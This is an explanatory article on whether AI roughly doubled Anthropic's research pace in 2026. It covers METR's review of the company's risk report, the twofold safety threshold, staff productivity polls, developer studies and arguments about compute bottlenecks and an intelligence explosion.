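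In a public report in August, Anthropic described AI's acceleration of its research as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in the private version of the report was just below twofold, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR said the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

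The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a twofold speed-up that AI plausibly caused. In early November Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it already has. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she calls the report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

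### How firm the twofold figure is

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 omits much of the uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it accounts for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty varies, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Lorica adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR suggested that this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

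One unusually large model can also look like a change of pace. Anthropic's Mythos seems to have been much bigger than its predecessors, and Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that later models might return to a slower trend. That view is still defensible based on public models alone. But METR also had scores for three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, and these made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic published an estimate of 1.7 with its model Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

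Progress may have both jumped and sped up. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace also fits quite well.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist accepts in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic sped up but doubts that AI was the reason. The best score on Epoch AI's index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, and it has risen at a steady rate since. Anthropic's scores also began to rise about twice as fast, but only in late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI doing the research, because agents were not good enough at the time. Anthropic's speed-up may likewise have come from adopting large-scale training for reasoning, a year after OpenAI did.

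Epoch AI's test of April 2026 fits this account, since Epoch linked faster progress on three of four measures to the arrival of reasoning models. METR also thinks causes other than AI played a large part in the speed-up in late 2025. However, Anthropic had offered a reasoning model since February 2025, so nostalgebraist has to assume the company scaled up this kind of training much later. METR saw Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and still judged that AI explained most of the speed-up by October 2026. Outsiders would need the same data to decide who is right.

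In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the industry's best public score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's models have gained about 29 points a year since October 2025 on METR's chart, although Anthropic's index is not identical to Epoch AI's. Both figures can be correct if Anthropic started behind. A company that started 10 points behind the leader and narrowed the gap by 15 points a year would catch up in eight months, and until then the industry's best score would rise at its usual pace. Once Anthropic is ahead, the best public score should rise faster too, unless the company doesn't release its best models.

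### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the overall pace had doubled, for example, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level.

Anthropic removed most of METR's reasons for the 80% figure, and the public evidence is mixed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

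In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff voted with emoji on how much more productive the company's best internal model made them. Their average answer was about 12 times, the largest number in the report. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months before. METR gave the polls very little weight. In a review in May, METR (2026) had rejected an earlier staff survey as evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and framing and because people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them.

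METR had seen this in its own experiment in spring 2025, when it recruited 16 experienced developers, who chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of them an hour or two long. METR randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for. As Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* explains, the developers first estimated how long each task would take without AI, so METR could compare the two groups of tasks fairly. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers believed AI had made them 20% more productive.

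Those tools are long out of date. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data suggesting that AI now does make developers faster. But the experiment had become less reliable, because it needs developers who will do some of their tasks without AI, and those whom AI helps most have the most reason to refuse. In METR's 2026 survey, 349 technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, but METR's *Featured Research* warns that even these figures may be too high.

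### From faster work to faster progress

A company whose researchers work 12 times as fast does not produce better models 12 times as fast. Cotra estimates how much AI would have to speed up researchers for overall progress to double:

1. AI improves through more training compute as well as better software. Suppose the two used to contribute equally and only software has sped up. Software then has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size and causes of the speed-up are uncertain.
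2. Better software requires experiments as well as researchers. If both matter equally and computation for experiments grows no faster than before, researchers' output has to rise by the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, researchers might need to work about 10 times as fast as they would without AI.

Cotra compares this to a time warp in which each researcher gets ten days for every day that passes outside. That would help much more than giving everyone nine extra colleagues, because a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done as one person. She is surprised by how well her estimate matches the 12 that staff reported, though she calls the estimate very uncertain.

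A sceptic can use the same steps to reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose AI makes researchers only twice as productive, the top of the range in METR's survey. Software would then improve about 1.4 times as fast, and overall progress would be about 1.2 times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes it as very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was speeding up staff even fourfold in Cotra's sense. If the speedup was still below fourfold in October, AI probably did not cause most of a doubling.

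The second step also assumes that extra researchers can replace computation fairly easily, which corresponds to a ρ of 0 in the formula for the compute bottleneck. If ρ is −0.2, tripling the pace of software progress takes about 12 times as much research labour instead of 9, and if ρ is −0.4, it takes about 22 times as much. A strong bottleneck therefore makes it less likely that AI assistants doubled Anthropic's overall pace. Conversely, if they did double it, that is a reason to think the bottleneck is weaker than sceptics suppose.

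### Assisted work and unaided work

Anthropic's figures mostly measure output. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026. By the second quarter, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code as in 2021–2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

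The company also tests how much each new model can speed up training code. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A computer can score the result immediately by timing the code, so this is close to the kind of bounded task that AI does best. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* points out that nobody has audited these figures, and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

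In September Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading it. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to doing all of it by the end of that year. His projection assumes that the rest of the work is about as easy to hand over as the first 26%. Companies usually automate the easiest tasks first, although a better model may handle the harder ones easily too.

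Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that it would soon contribute more by itself. In his statement, McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make, on its own, the most important contributions to training a model.

OpenAI has set milestones for unaided work, and said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work and set its priorities. Help Net Security reported that month that people had stepped in on more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

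In September Ramez Naam read OpenAI's data as showing no growth in the length of research task its agents could complete. His newer analysis, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that the length of task the agents complete 80% of the time did grow between June and October, but far more slowly than forecasters would expect from METR's benchmark of task length. Naam thinks such benchmarks are misleading because they favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real research is messier.

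OpenAI's 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours implies, roughly, that an agent would complete half of four-hour tasks and 80% of those that take about an hour and a quarter. This assumes that the typical task in that range takes six hours and that the agent is equally likely to fail at any point. On its own benchmark, METR estimated that an early version of Mythos Preview could complete half of the tasks that take a person at least 16 hours. Some of the gap may reflect a real difference between the companies, since the two figures are for different companies' models. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because it has published less detail than OpenAI.

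AI agents could also speed up researchers' work a lot even if their ability to work unaided grows slowly. Suppose an agent gets stuck once in every six-hour task, and a researcher needs ten minutes to put it right. The agent can't finish any of these tasks unaided, but each ten minutes of the researcher's time now yields six hours of work. She could fit 48 of these interventions into an eight-hour day and get 36 times as much done as before. To go faster, she would need agents that get stuck less often. She would also need time to decide what the agents should do next, which would reduce the gain.

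### A faster pace or an accelerating one

A twofold speed-up is modest evidence for an intelligence explosion. If METR is right about the cause, AI can already speed up AI research a great deal, and people who expected its effect to stay small were wrong. But an explosion would require the pace to keep rising, and one year of faster progress can hardly show that.

Suppose Anthropic's models gained 29 points in the year after October 2025, compared with about 15 a year before. At least three patterns would produce the same total, but they lead to very different places:

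| Pattern | Points gained after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jump of 14 points, then the old pace | 29 | 44 | 59 |
| A steady 29 points a year | 29 | 58 | 87 |
| A pace that doubles every year | 29 | 87 | 203 |

The scores of the unreleased models are evidence against a single jump, but a steady pace is much harder to distinguish from one that keeps doubling. Halfway through the first year, the models would have gained 14.5 points at a steady pace and about 12 at a doubling pace. dprkay points out that scores can differ by 1.6 or 1.7 points between what seem to be versions of the same model, so a gap of 2.5 points could easily be noise. METR says its estimate might be too low, partly because there are signs that some growth rates have recently risen further. It says the estimate might also be too high, partly because Anthropic had an unusually slow period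 before the speed-up.

Even a steady pace of 29 points a year would correspond to a more than 80-fold increase in effective compute every year, if 15 points still correspond to a tenfold increase, as they have in the past. That pace would be fast enough for Smith's forecast of superhuman AI without an explosion.

According to Cotra's third step, even a steady pace requires AI to keep making researchers faster. If Anthropic keeps up its doubled pace for several years without adding chips any faster, its AI must be getting steadily better at research, and the graph of its scores would be a straight line even though the feedback loop was growing stronger.

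METR found no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, data or computation that would stop further progress within 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as new information came in. Progress could also continue over that period without speeding up again, but Cotra's warning that superintelligence could arrive within a year depends on the acceleration compounding.

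The staff polls allow a crude check on this, because exaggeration matters little if people exaggerate by the same factor each time. Staff reported that the best model in October helped them twice as much as Mythos 5 had a few months earlier. If that took four months, Anthropic's models probably gained about 10 points in that time, and the boost to research grew by about 7% per point. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for self-sustaining acceleration was about 15% per point. To reach it, the reported boost would have had to double in about two months rather than four.
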